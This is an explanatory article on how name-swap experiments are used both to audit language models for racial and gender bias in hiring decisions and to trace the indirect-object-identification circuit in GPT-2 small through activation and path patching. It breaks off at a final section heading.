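# Name swaps in fairness audits and circuit analysis of language models

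## What is a name swap, and why do two fields rely on it?

A name swap replaces one personal name in a text with another and leaves the rest unchanged. Two groups of researchers use name swaps to study language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Fairness auditors swap names to test whether a model treats people differently by race or gender. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside a model, do it to trace how information moves from the prompt to the answer.

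A name swap replaces one name in a prompt with another, such as Brody with Shanika in "Brody has applied for a job as a carpenter". In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) asked several models to write emails telling applicants the outcome of their applications. The prompts named the applicant but did not give the decision, so the model had to choose. In one example, Llama2, which Meta released in 2023, wrote an acceptance for Brody and a rejection for Shanika.

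An auditor would record the changed decision. If many such pairs gave the same result, the auditor would conclude that the model responds to something about the names, and could stop there. A circuit researcher would use the same two prompts to find out how the change came about. A circuit is a small part of a model's computation that researchers propose as the explanation of one behaviour. The researcher would save the model's internal numbers during both runs and test which of them carry the difference from the applicant's name to the point where the model writes "congratulations" or "unfortunately" in the email. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the auditor's kind of study behavioural because it looks only at inputs and outputs. Mechanistic study examines the computations in between.

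### What happens to a name inside a model

A language model continues text by taking in a sequence of tokens and giving a score to every token that might come next. A token may be a whole word or a piece of one. The program that cuts text into tokens, called the tokenizer, keeps some names whole and splits others. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) give the example of Emily, which a tokenizer may keep whole, and Emilee, which it may split into "Emi" and "lee". A single-token name is one that a given model's tokenizer keeps whole, though another model's tokenizer may split it.

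The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) likens to a definition without context. Apart from an adjustment for position, "Mary" starts with the same numbers in a love letter and in a court record. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the list. Researchers call the running total of the embedding and all updates so far the residual stream, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as the model's main "information highway". An activation is what the model computes at a given layer and token position. Because the parts of the model add to a common total, researchers can ask what each part contributed.

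Much of the computation in a layer handles each token position separately, while attention heads bring information from earlier positions to the current one, weighting some positions heavily and others hardly at all. Without attention heads, a name at the start of a prompt could not influence a word forty tokens later. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that circuit researchers have studied closely, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads. In models of this type, heads cannot use information from later positions, so every activation before the name is the same in both runs of a name swap, and any difference begins at the name.

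At the last position, the model turns its activations into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. If one name's logit is 3 higher than another's, that name is e³, or about 20, times as probable.

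Circuit researchers regularly use that gap. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small and measured success by the logit difference, which is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. A positive value means the model favours the right name.

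### The counterfactual pair

The prompts about Brody and Shanika form a counterfactual pair, two texts that are identical except for the feature under study. The pair is called counterfactual because researchers use it to ask what the model would have done if the applicant had a different name. For example, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that rank emergency patients by urgency, keeps the complaint, vital signs, medical history, medications and allergies the same within each pair. The replacement name comes from a name pool, the list of names an experiment draws from.

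The measured effect is a subtraction:

effect of the swap = Y(text with name a) − Y(text with name b)

Y is whatever number the experimenter measures from the model, such as 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, an urgency score, a probability or a logit difference. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of models that stand in for human survey respondents, uses the same subtraction to measure the effect of changing one field of a respondent's profile, such as gender or education. Exchanging a and b reverses the sign, so the experimenter must state which direction counts as positive.

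If a feature is irrelevant to a decision, changing it should leave the model's output as it was. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) state this ideal formally in *When Names Change Verdicts* and illustrate it with two résumés that are identical except for the name, James Smith on one and Jamal Washington on the other. When the two decisions differ, they record a flip, and the flip rate is the share of pairs that flip.

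The flip rate and the average effect can differ. Suppose an auditor runs 100 pairs. In five of them, only the applicant with name a gets an interview, and in another five, only the applicant with name b does. The flip rate is 10 per cent, but the average effect is zero because the gains and losses cancel. This model is sensitive to names but favours neither group, and an auditor has to report both figures to show this.

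Chance can affect the result of the subtraction. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), an OpenAI study that kept the prompt fixed and varied the user's stored name, points out that a chatbot may answer differently even when both stay the same. Y therefore has to be an average over repeated runs. A claim about a group also requires averaging over names, since Brody and Shanika are only two examples. An and colleagues used 300 first names, fifty for each combination of two genders and three racial or ethnic groups.

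Circuit researchers also subtract, but they add an intermediate step. A name swap changes many activations, and most of those changes may not affect the answer. To find the ones that do, researchers use activation patching, copying activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another to see whether the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher runs the model on one prompt of the pair and saves the activations, then runs it on the other prompt while overwriting a chosen set of activations with the saved ones. The output usually falls between what the two prompts would have produced on their own, and how far it moves shows how much the chosen activations matter.

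In simplified form, the measure that Barez and colleagues give for a component S is:

effect of S = M(ordinary run) − M(run with the activations of S replaced)

Here M is a measure such as the logit difference. Unlike the auditor's formula, this one uses the same text in both terms. The other name enters only through the replacement activations, so the researcher can tie the change in output to one place in the network.

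### What each field assumes about names

Auditors choose names for their social meaning. Social scientists cannot change a real applicant's race and watch the employer decide again, so they run correspondence experiments, in which they send otherwise identical applications under different names and compare the responses. Many audits of language models follow the design of a 2004 résumé experiment by two economists. They use group-associated names, meaning that most of a name's bearers belong to one recorded race or gender, though the name does not settle the identity of any one bearer.

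The method is also practical. An auditor only has to check whether the two decisions agree, not whether Brody deserved the job. Names also reach deployed systems in ordinary use, and Nayeem and Rafiei mention résumés, email signatures, user profiles and the stored memory of chatbots. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, still includes a "First-Person Fairness Evaluation".

A name swap works in an audit only if the name carries only the meaning the auditor intends. But in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, an audit that used Chilean surnames as signs of social status, Abdullah X (2026) writes, "A name rarely points to one clean attribute."

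Circuit researchers treat a name in the IOI task as a label, much like x or y in algebra, and set aside its social meaning. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random single-token names, places and objects, and they wanted an explanation that would hold for whichever names came up. They separate the value of a name, which varies from sentence to sentence, from the constant fact that an attention head is outputting a name. Choosing names at random also means the model must get the answer from the sentence rather than from a remembered fact about a name such as Mary.

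Researchers still use the IOI task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the right answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, and because the prompts vary along controlled dimensions such as names, places and objects. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes IOI, with pairs that invert either the position of a name or the name itself. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. They again sampled distinct names and used only single tokens.

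The two fields' assumptions are in tension. If Brody and Shanika were interchangeable labels in every computation, every audit would find an effect of zero, apart from noise. But a circuit that researchers found with one list of names might fail with another if the social meaning of names affected every computation. Both fields can be right only if that meaning matters for some tasks and not for others. For instance, it might affect how a model judges an applicant but not how it repeats a name from earlier in the sentence. Experiments are needed to test this, and the answer may differ from model to model.

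Auditors and circuit researchers both assume, usually without saying so, that the edit changes only one thing. Auditors take it to be the group that the name suggests, and circuit researchers take it to be which label fills the slot. Neither formula can be used to test this assumption, because the subtraction measures the combined effect of everything that differs between the two texts.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this for patching with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that respond differently to Merkel and Biden. It misses components that the change doesn't affect, such as any that register only that the answer is a country. By the same reasoning, it would also find components that respond to the politicians' gender, even if the researcher wasn't interested in gender. Auditors face a related problem.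 The main edit in *EQUITRIAGE* changed the patient's stated gender and first name together, so the researchers needed extra conditions, including one that changed only the name, to separate the two effects.

A confound is a property that changes along with the one under study and could explain the result. Names have several likely confounds, so Nayeem and Rafiei's warning that "matched names are not necessarily matched inputs" applies to both audits and circuit studies. A name may suggest the income and education of the family that chose it, so a comparison meant to test the effect of race also tests that of social class. Names go in and out of fashion, and a swap can make an applicant seem thirty years older. Some names are far more frequent than others in a model's training text, which may affect how well the model handles them regardless of what they signify. Some have a famous bearer,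 and a model may then draw on facts about that person. Names also differ in their number of tokens. When a three-token name replaces a single-token name, every later word moves two positions along, so a researcher who copies activations position by position will no longer be matching corresponding words. This last confound varies by model, because one tokenizer may split names that another keeps whole.

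## What have name swaps shown about bias in models' decisions?

Name swaps have shown that many language models treat otherwise identical people slightly differently depending on their names. Which group gains depends on the model, the task and the names. Most of the evidence concerns hiring. In a 2026 audit of fourteen models, the one model from 2023 favoured applicants with White-associated names, while the thirteen later models either favoured applicants with Black-associated names or showed no clear preference. Audits published in 2024 had conflicting results about which group models favour, sometimes for the same model.

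### The experiments on human employers

Auditors took the method from labour economics, along with many of the names. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), sent 4,870 invented résumés to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago newspapers. For most advertisements, they picked two stronger and two weaker résumés. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a White-associated name and the other a Black-associated name. They counted callbacks, meaning phone calls or emails inviting the applicant to an interview.

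Résumés with White-associated names drew callbacks 9.65 per cent of the time, and those with Black-associated names 6.45 per cent. The callback gap, the difference between these rates, was 3.2 percentage points, making the rate for White-associated names 50 per cent higher. An extra year of work experience raised the chance of a callback by about 0.4 percentage points, so a White-associated name helped about as much as eight more years of experience.

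To choose the names, Bertrand and Mullainathan searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for first names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they would expect someone with each name to be. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome because many respondents did not recognise them as Black, even though they were distinctively Black in the birth records.

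Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, sending 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies, up to eight for each job. They kept the earlier study's nine first names for each combination of race and gender. They added ten more from a database of North Carolina speeding tickets, choosing names for which more than 90 per cent of bearers belonged to one race. They took distinctive surnames from the 2010 census.

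Employers contacted 25.1 per cent of applicants with White-associated names within 30 days and 23.0 per cent of those with Black-associated names, a gap of about 2.1 points. The gap varied widely between companies, and the most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was almost zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

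Audits of models avoid one limitation of the human experiments. An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so the economists had to send different résumés and rely on random assignment to even out the differences. If a model starts afresh with each prompt, an auditor can give it the same résumé under both names and compare the decisions pair by pair.

### Fourteen models, one test

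Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used this advantage to audit fourteen models from eight developers, released between May 2023 and April 2026. They collected about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, chosen to match the mix of companies in the 2022 experiment. For each advertisement they built four pairs of applicant profiles, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differed only in first and last name.

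The researchers prompted the model to act as a hiring manager, read one profile and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the candidate a phone interview. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to zero. At zero, a model always picks the highest-scoring token, so two runs on the same prompt should nearly always give the same answer.

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, the callback gap was 2.12 points in favour of White-associated names. Most pairs contributed nothing to this figure, because the model gave both profiles the same answer. In 953 pairs it called back only the applicant with the White-associated name, and in 443 pairs only the applicant with the Black-associated name. Since the two groups are the same size, the gap follows directly from these counts:

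callback gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 per cent

Statisticians call the 1,396 pairs with different answers discordant. They make up 5.8 per cent of all pairs, which is the flip rate.

McNemar's test asks whether chance could produce such a lopsided split. If the model had no preference between the groups, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The expected split would then be 698 to 698. With b for the pairs that favour one group and c for the pairs that favour the other, the test statistic is:

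χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. If the model had no preference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time and 10.83 only 0.1 per cent of the time, so a value of 185.6 all but rules out chance. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, which is not quite true because four pairs share each advertisement. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole advertisements and obtained a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

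The table gives the results for all fourteen models, in the audit's order. A positive gap favours White-associated names. The last column is the sum of the two counts, divided by 24,024.

| Model | Callback gap (points) | Only White-associated name called back | Only Black-associated name called back | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | 1,099 | 1,183 | 9.5% |
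| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | 404 | 571 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 | 428 | 467 | 3.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | 926 | 1,016 | 8.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | 985 | 1,234 | 9.2% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | 786 | 881 | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | 543 | 792 | 5.6% |
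| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | 5.9% |

All thirteen later models have a negative gap. The four smallest gaps, from −0.14 to −0.35 points, could be due to chance. The other nine are statistically significant, although those for Gemini and Grok are not after correcting for the fourteen tests run. The pattern is similar for gender, for which thirteen models have results. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the other twelve models, ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points in Claude 3 Haiku, and two had no clear gap.

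Some models with almost no gap still changed many answers. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but the changes split almost evenly between the two directions, and McNemar's statistic is about 0.6. Gemma-4-31B changed its answer least often of all the models, yet it has a significant gap because nearly two thirds of its changes went the same way. An applicant who loses an interview because of a name may care more about the flip rate than the gap, though some of those flips might also happen after any other small edit to the profile.

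GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points was about the same as the gap among human employers, which was 2.1 points in the 2022 experiment's headline figure. Gao and colleagues describe the model's gap as larger, but they give the employers' figure as 1.6 points. The comparison is loose because the model selected 91 per cent of applicants and the employers contacted only 24 per cent. White-associated names therefore received about 2 per cent more callbacks from the model and 9 per cent more from the employers. But the model rejected applicants with Black-associated names about a quarter more often than those with White-associated names.

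The researchers took the names from the two human experiments and drew them at random with equal probability. They don't report matching the names on frequency in ordinary text or on token count. The economists had chosen the names to signal race to human readers, so they had no reason to match token counts. Differences in frequency or token count could therefore contribute to the gaps in the table.

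### Audits from 2024

Several 2024 audits of models from that year and the year before together show how much the result can change with the audit's design. In the hiring emails that An and colleagues collected, the gap between the highest and lowest group acceptance rates ranged from 1.6 to 3.78 percentage points across five models. Hispanic men had the lowest rate in three of the five. In GPT-3.5-turbo, Hispanic women had the highest rate, at 28.2 per cent, and Hispanic men the lowest, at 24.5 per cent. An audit that compared only racial groups would have averaged these two rates and missed the largest difference in the data.

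For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used a public records request to obtain files, including résumés and recorded interviews, on 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They made eight versions of each file, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, and asked models to rate each candidate from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones.

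Besides changing names, the researchers changed pronouns and titles to match the assigned gender, so their gender result reflects several cues. They also gave each candidate one of three Texas universities at random. Within one gender, only the name varied systematically with race. The *Supplemental Material for "Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities"*, which accompanies a later version of the study with eleven models, converts the ratings into hiring decisions. The groups' hiring rates then differ by a few percentage points, and the differences are largest when only candidates with the top rating are hired.

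The researchers also asked the models to state each candidate's race and gender. In most cases the answer matched the intended group more than 90 per cent of the time, so the names conveyed race and gender as intended. The models' ratings of the original applicants had also differed somewhat between groups, and removing names and pronouns from those files had little effect on the differences. Other details in a file can still reveal race and gender, and an audit that changes only names cannot detect how a model responds to them.

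In *What's in a Name?*, Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024) found disparities in the other direction. They asked models for advice involving a named person, for example when negotiating to buy a car, and names associated with Black women led to the least favourable outcomes. Gaebler and colleagues cite this result as a reason not to generalise from one use of a model to another.

The largest preference for White-associated names came from embedding models, which convert a whole document into one list of numbers and don't write text. A search system then ranks résumés by how closely their lists match that of a job description. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three of these models in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They put different names at the top of more than 500 real résumés, selected the best-matching 10 per cent for each job description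 and checked whether all demographic groups appeared equally often among them.

The researchers ran 27 such tests, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations. White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85.1 per cent of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6 per cent. When the researchers compared only men, White-associated names had the advantage in all 27. These percentages show how consistent the preference was across tests, but not how many applicants it would affect, so the 85.1 per cent is not comparable with a callback gap of 2.12 points.

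### When the output is text

Many systems that handle names don't make yes-or-no decisions. For example, a recruiter may ask a model to summarise a résumé and then decide based on the summary. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Bias in the Tails*, using nearly one million summaries written by four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They built artificial résumés from official occupation descriptions and gave each one eight names in turn, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. Each summary had to state facts from the résumé in its first three sentences and assess the applicant's fit for the job in the fourth.

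The factual sentences stayed largely the same whichever name was on the résumé. The assessments were usually similar too, but a small share changed noticeably. For example, Llama's summary of a candidate for chief executive included "the ability to direct staff" when the candidate had an Asian woman's name. When the same candidate had a Black man's name, the summary listed "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability", which reads more like a record of what the candidate had done.

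The researchers then had two models score the applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. When the models read the résumés directly, average scores differed between the groups. When they read only the assessment sentence, the group differences became negligible, but scores for the same résumé varied more from name to name. With GPT-4o-mini scoring, the share of résumés whose highest and lowest scores differed by at least two points rose from 5.4 to 14.0 per cent. Nghiem and colleagues call this symmetric instability, because the name affects the score but no group consistently gains.

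Two further results limit what this means in practice. When the judges read the full summary, the share of large disagreements fell back to 5.9 per cent, close to the figure for the résumés themselves. The researchers also ran every prompt twice with the same name to see how much the wording varied by chance. In 72 to 88 per cent of the cases where a new name changed the assessment unusually strongly, rerunning the prompt with the same name did too. Most of the instability therefore appeared where the model's wording already varied between runs, and the name swap added to that variation.

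OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* used a language model to compare the answers that ChatGPT gave to users with different names. It reported that fewer than 1 per cent of the name-based differences reflected a harmful stereotype. ChatGPT was answering everyday requests, not judging people. The low figure is compatible with a measurable gap in hiring, because a name has little influence on the answers to most chatbot requests.

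### Why the findings point in different directions

Differences between models account for some of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues used the same advertisements, profiles, prompt and name lists throughout, and the direction of the gap still differed between models. They suggest that the training developers use to turn a text-continuing system into an assistant first overcorrected a preference learned from human writing and then moved closer to neutral. The three OpenAI models they compare fit this account, with gaps of +2.12, −0.61 and −0.14 points. But the audit did not vary the training, so it cannot confirm the cause. Only one model in the panel dates from 2023, which is little evidence about a whole generation. Release date is also not the only factor, since the two Llama models came out within months of each other and have gaps of −3.01 and −0.16 points.

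Three of the audits tested GPT-3.5-turbo, and their results did not all agree. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured White-associated and male names. In the emails that An and colleagues collected, its acceptance rate was below average for White men and higher for women than for men in every racial group. Gaebler and colleagues found that it rated women and minority candidates higher. The three teams may have used different versions, since OpenAI updated the model under the same name, but it is still hard to attribute all of the disagreement to differences between models.

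The three teams used different tasks. One showed the model a short profile and an advertisement, another gave it only a name, a job title and at most a line about qualifications, and the third supplied a full application for a teaching job. Gaebler and colleagues tested two possible explanations for their result. They removed the interview transcripts, and separately they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. GPT-3.5 still gave higher ratings to women and minority candidates, so neither the interviews nor the district's population explains why it favored them.

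Changing what the prompt says about an applicant's qualifications can reverse which group a model favours. When An and colleagues gave no information about qualifications, Llama2-13b accepted 34.8 per cent of Black women and 30.6 per cent of White men. When they described the applicant as "somewhat qualified", the figures were 33.1 and 37.1 per cent. Rewording alone seems to matter less. Gaebler and colleagues produced four new versions of their prompt by translating it into another language and back, and the gaps in GPT-3.5 changed only slightly. Testing several paraphrases therefore does not show that a result would hold for a candidate with different qualifications.

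What an audit can find also depends on how it records the model's decision. If the model answers yes or no, swapping the name changes the answer only when the applicant is close to the cutoff. In An and colleagues' study, Mistral-7b accepted nearly all "highly qualified" applicants and almost none who were "not qualified", so acceptance rates in each category differed by less than one percentage point between groups. For "somewhat qualified" applicants, the rate was 52.8 per cent for White men and 42.9 per cent for White women. The same model can therefore look even-handed or strongly biased depending on how many borderline applicants the auditor includes. A rating from 1 to 5 can show smaller differences, but many of these would not affect who gets the job.

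Finally, the audits used different names. An and colleagues changed only first names, Wilson and Caliskan gave every applicant the surname Williams, and Gao and colleagues changed both names. Wilson and Caliskan also provide the clearest evidence that the choice of names matters. For their main experiment, they chose White-associated names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large collection of text as the Black-associated ones, to reflect the sizes of the two US populations. When they repeated the tests with White-associated names that were about as frequent as the Black-associated ones, Black-associated names now had the advantage in 51.9 per cent of the tests and White-associated names in 22.2 per cent.

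Both lists are defensible, but for different purposes. The first is closer to the names in a real pool of applicants, so it gives a better idea of who would lose out if an employer used the system. The second removes a difference between the groups that is unrelated to what the names mean, so it is a better test of whether the models respond to race. Gao and colleagues used unmatched names, so the size of each model's gap is ambiguous in the same way. Their comparison between models is more reliable because every model was given names from the same lists, although models may also differ in how strongly they react to rare names.

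## How do name swaps reveal a circuit?

Researchers swap names to change one piece of information in a prompt, then use activation patching to find the components that carry that information. Wang and colleagues used this approach to trace a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The approach cannot find a component that responds the same way to every name in the pool, because swapping names doesn't change its activations.

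The IOI task has a simple solution. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a reader can list the names, cross out the one that appears twice and answer with the one that remains. Wang and colleagues investigated whether GPT-2 small does something similar. In most of their 15 templates, two people do something together and then one gives the other an object. Each template has two versions, with the repeated name either first or second in the opening clause. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names. Because every name, place and object is a single token, any two sentences from the same template line up token by token.

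Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was more probable than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of sentences, and its average probability was 49 per cent.

### One sentence through the circuit

At each position, an attention head computes a query and compares it with a key from every position so far. The better the match, the more weight that position gets. The head then adds up the values from these positions, each multiplied by its weight, and adds the result to the residual stream. Researchers say that a head attends to the positions that get most of the weight.

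In the sentence about Mary and John, the first step to the answer takes place at "went", the word after the first "John". Two previous-token heads copy information about "John" into the activations at that position.

At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first one. They write its location into the residual stream, which also signals that the name is a repeat. Four induction heads provide the same information in a different way. Their queries match positions that follow an earlier "John", so they attend to "went" and pass on its location. Two of the duplicate-token heads also attend to repeats in sequences of random tokens, so they respond to repetition in general. The third did not stand out in that test, but in ordinary web text it attends to an earlier occurrence when the repeated word is a name.

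The remaining steps happen at "to", the last word, where the model produces its answer. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend mainly to the second "John" and move information from there to the last word. Their output changes the queries of three name mover heads so that they attend less to "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59, and copy that name into the output, which raises its logit.

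Wang and colleagues checked that the name movers copy names. They took the activations at a name's position and calculated what each head would write if it attended only to that position, and which tokens this would favour. For the name movers, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

Two negative name mover heads instead lower the logit of the name they attend to. The researchers speculate that this hedging limits the penalty for confident mistakes. The last class consists of eight backup name mover heads, which mostly matter when the ordinary name movers are disabled.

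### How patching finds the heads

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe activation patching as three runs. For the sentence about Mary and John, they are:

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on the original sentence and save its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** Change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John", and run the model on the edited sentence.
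3. **Patched run.** Run the edited sentence again, but overwrite the output of one head with the output saved from the clean run.

The researcher then calculates how much of the original answer the head has restored. With LD for the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", the formula is:

patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose LD is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and −2.1 in the patched run. The effect is 1.4 / 7 = 0.2, so patching this head alone restores a fifth of the difference. The researcher repeats the patched run for each of the 144 heads and averages the results over many sentences.

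This score measures a head's total effect, including its effect through later heads. Patching a duplicate-token head changes the output of the S-inhibition heads, which changes the output of the name movers, which changes the answer. A duplicate-token head can therefore have a high score even though it writes nothing about Mary, and the score doesn't show which heads use the information it does write.

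Wang and colleagues designed path patching to separate these effects. It extends a method that Vig and colleagues used in 2020 to study gender bias in language models. Path patching measures how one head, the sender, affects one chosen receiver without going through any other head. The receiver can be the model's final output or an input to a later head. The other half of the pair is an ABC prompt, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The steps are:

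1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the ABC prompt, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original sentence again. Overwrite the sender's output with its output from the ABC prompt, and hold every other head at its original output.
3. Save what the receiver would get in this run. Any change must have come from the sender, because no other head could react.
4. Run the original sentence one last time with the saved value in the receiver. Let everything after the receiver respond normally, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

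The researchers used this procedure to work backwards from the answer. With the final output as the receiver, three heads (the name movers) caused a large fall in the logit difference, and two (the negative name movers) caused a large rise. Next they took the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. They then found duplicate-token and induction heads by using the S-inhibition heads' values as the receiver, and the previous-token heads by using the keys at "went".

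This search missed the backup name movers. When the researchers disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, though they had expected the model to fail. The backups had taken over the copying. A researcher who tests heads one at a time can therefore underestimate those that matter only when others fail.

### Mean ablation

To test whether the heads they had found to matter could do the task alone, Wang and colleagues switched off all the attention heads outside this circuit. They counted each head only at the token position where it acts, such as "to" for a name mover. By this measure, the circuit makes up 1.1 per cent of all combinations of head and token position.

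The obvious way to switch off a head is to set its output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on a head's usual output. The researchers found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average:

1. Generate many ABC prompts from the same template as the test sentence.
2. Run the model on them and average each head's output at each token position.
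3. Run the model on the test sentence, and replace the output of every head outside the circuit with its average for that position.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the full model.

Averaging within one template preserves the grammar, because each position always has the same role, such as the verb or the second name. The average also has to come from ABC prompts, in which no name repeats. One name always repeats in ordinary IOI sentences, so an average over them would still contain the information that a repeat had occurred.

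When the researchers ablated everything outside the circuit in this way, it kept 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. They also looked for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. Removing random groups or whole classes of heads produced small gaps between the two, but a targeted search found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The full model must therefore have ways of doing the task that the circuit doesn't include.

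The circuit also contains only attention heads. The researchers left the feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, running throughout. In a separate test, disabling the first of these layers reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model relies on some early processing of individual words that the circuit does not describe.

### What different edits keep and remove

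The edit to the prompt determines which information a patching experiment can trace. The table compares three edits of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Edit | Edited sentence | Right answer | What it keeps | What it changes or removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two names | When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | The second name is the one that repeats | Which name repeats |
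| Replace the repeated name with a third | When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave a drink to | None | "Mary" and "John" in the opening clause | The repetition |
| Use an ABC prompt with three new names | When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to | None | The grammar, and a name in each of the three places | The repetition and both original names |

The names can also be exchanged in only part of the sentence. "When John and Mary went to the store ..." still has "Mary" as its answer, but the repeated name now comes first in the opening clause. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) used both kinds of exchange on GPT-2 small. Exchanging the names only in the opening clause changes the position of the repeated name, while exchanging them throughout changes which name is repeated. This let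 them test whether a part of the residual stream carries the repeated name's position or its identity.

Wang and colleagues had earlier used such edits to find out what information the name movers receive from the S-inhibition heads. It could be the name to avoid, "John", or the position to avoid, that of the second name in the sentence. They ran the original sentence but replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with their output from various edited sentences. Without a patch, the logit difference was 3.55. It fell to 1.77 when the patch indicated the wrong name but the right position, and to −0.99 when it indicated the right name but the wrong position. With both wrong it was −3.16, so "John" now led "Mary" by almost as much as "Mary" had led "John" without a patch.

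A simple sum fits all six combinations they tried, with an average error of 7 per cent of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × place + 0.99 × name

Here "place" is 1 if the patch indicates the right place and −1 if the wrong one. "Name" is 1 for the right name, −1 for the wrong one, and 0 for a name that isn't in the sentence. The place counts more than twice as much as the name. This supports the idea that GPT-2 small treats names largely as interchangeable labels in this task, at least for names like those in the pool.

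Different edits can also reveal different parts of the same circuit. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary" and patched using the logit difference as the metric, they found three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they instead kept the second "John" and replaced both names in the opening clause with random ones, they found all three name movers and both negative name movers, but none of the S-inhibition heads.

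The circuit suggests why. Suppose the opening clause now reads "When Alice and Bob went to the store". Restoring an S-inhibition head's original output makes the name movers copy the first name, which is now "Alice", so the difference between "Mary" and "John" hardly changes. Restoring a name mover's original output adds "Mary" directly. A researcher who tried only one of these edits could easily have missed half of the circuit.

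### Why researchers replace names instead of adding noise

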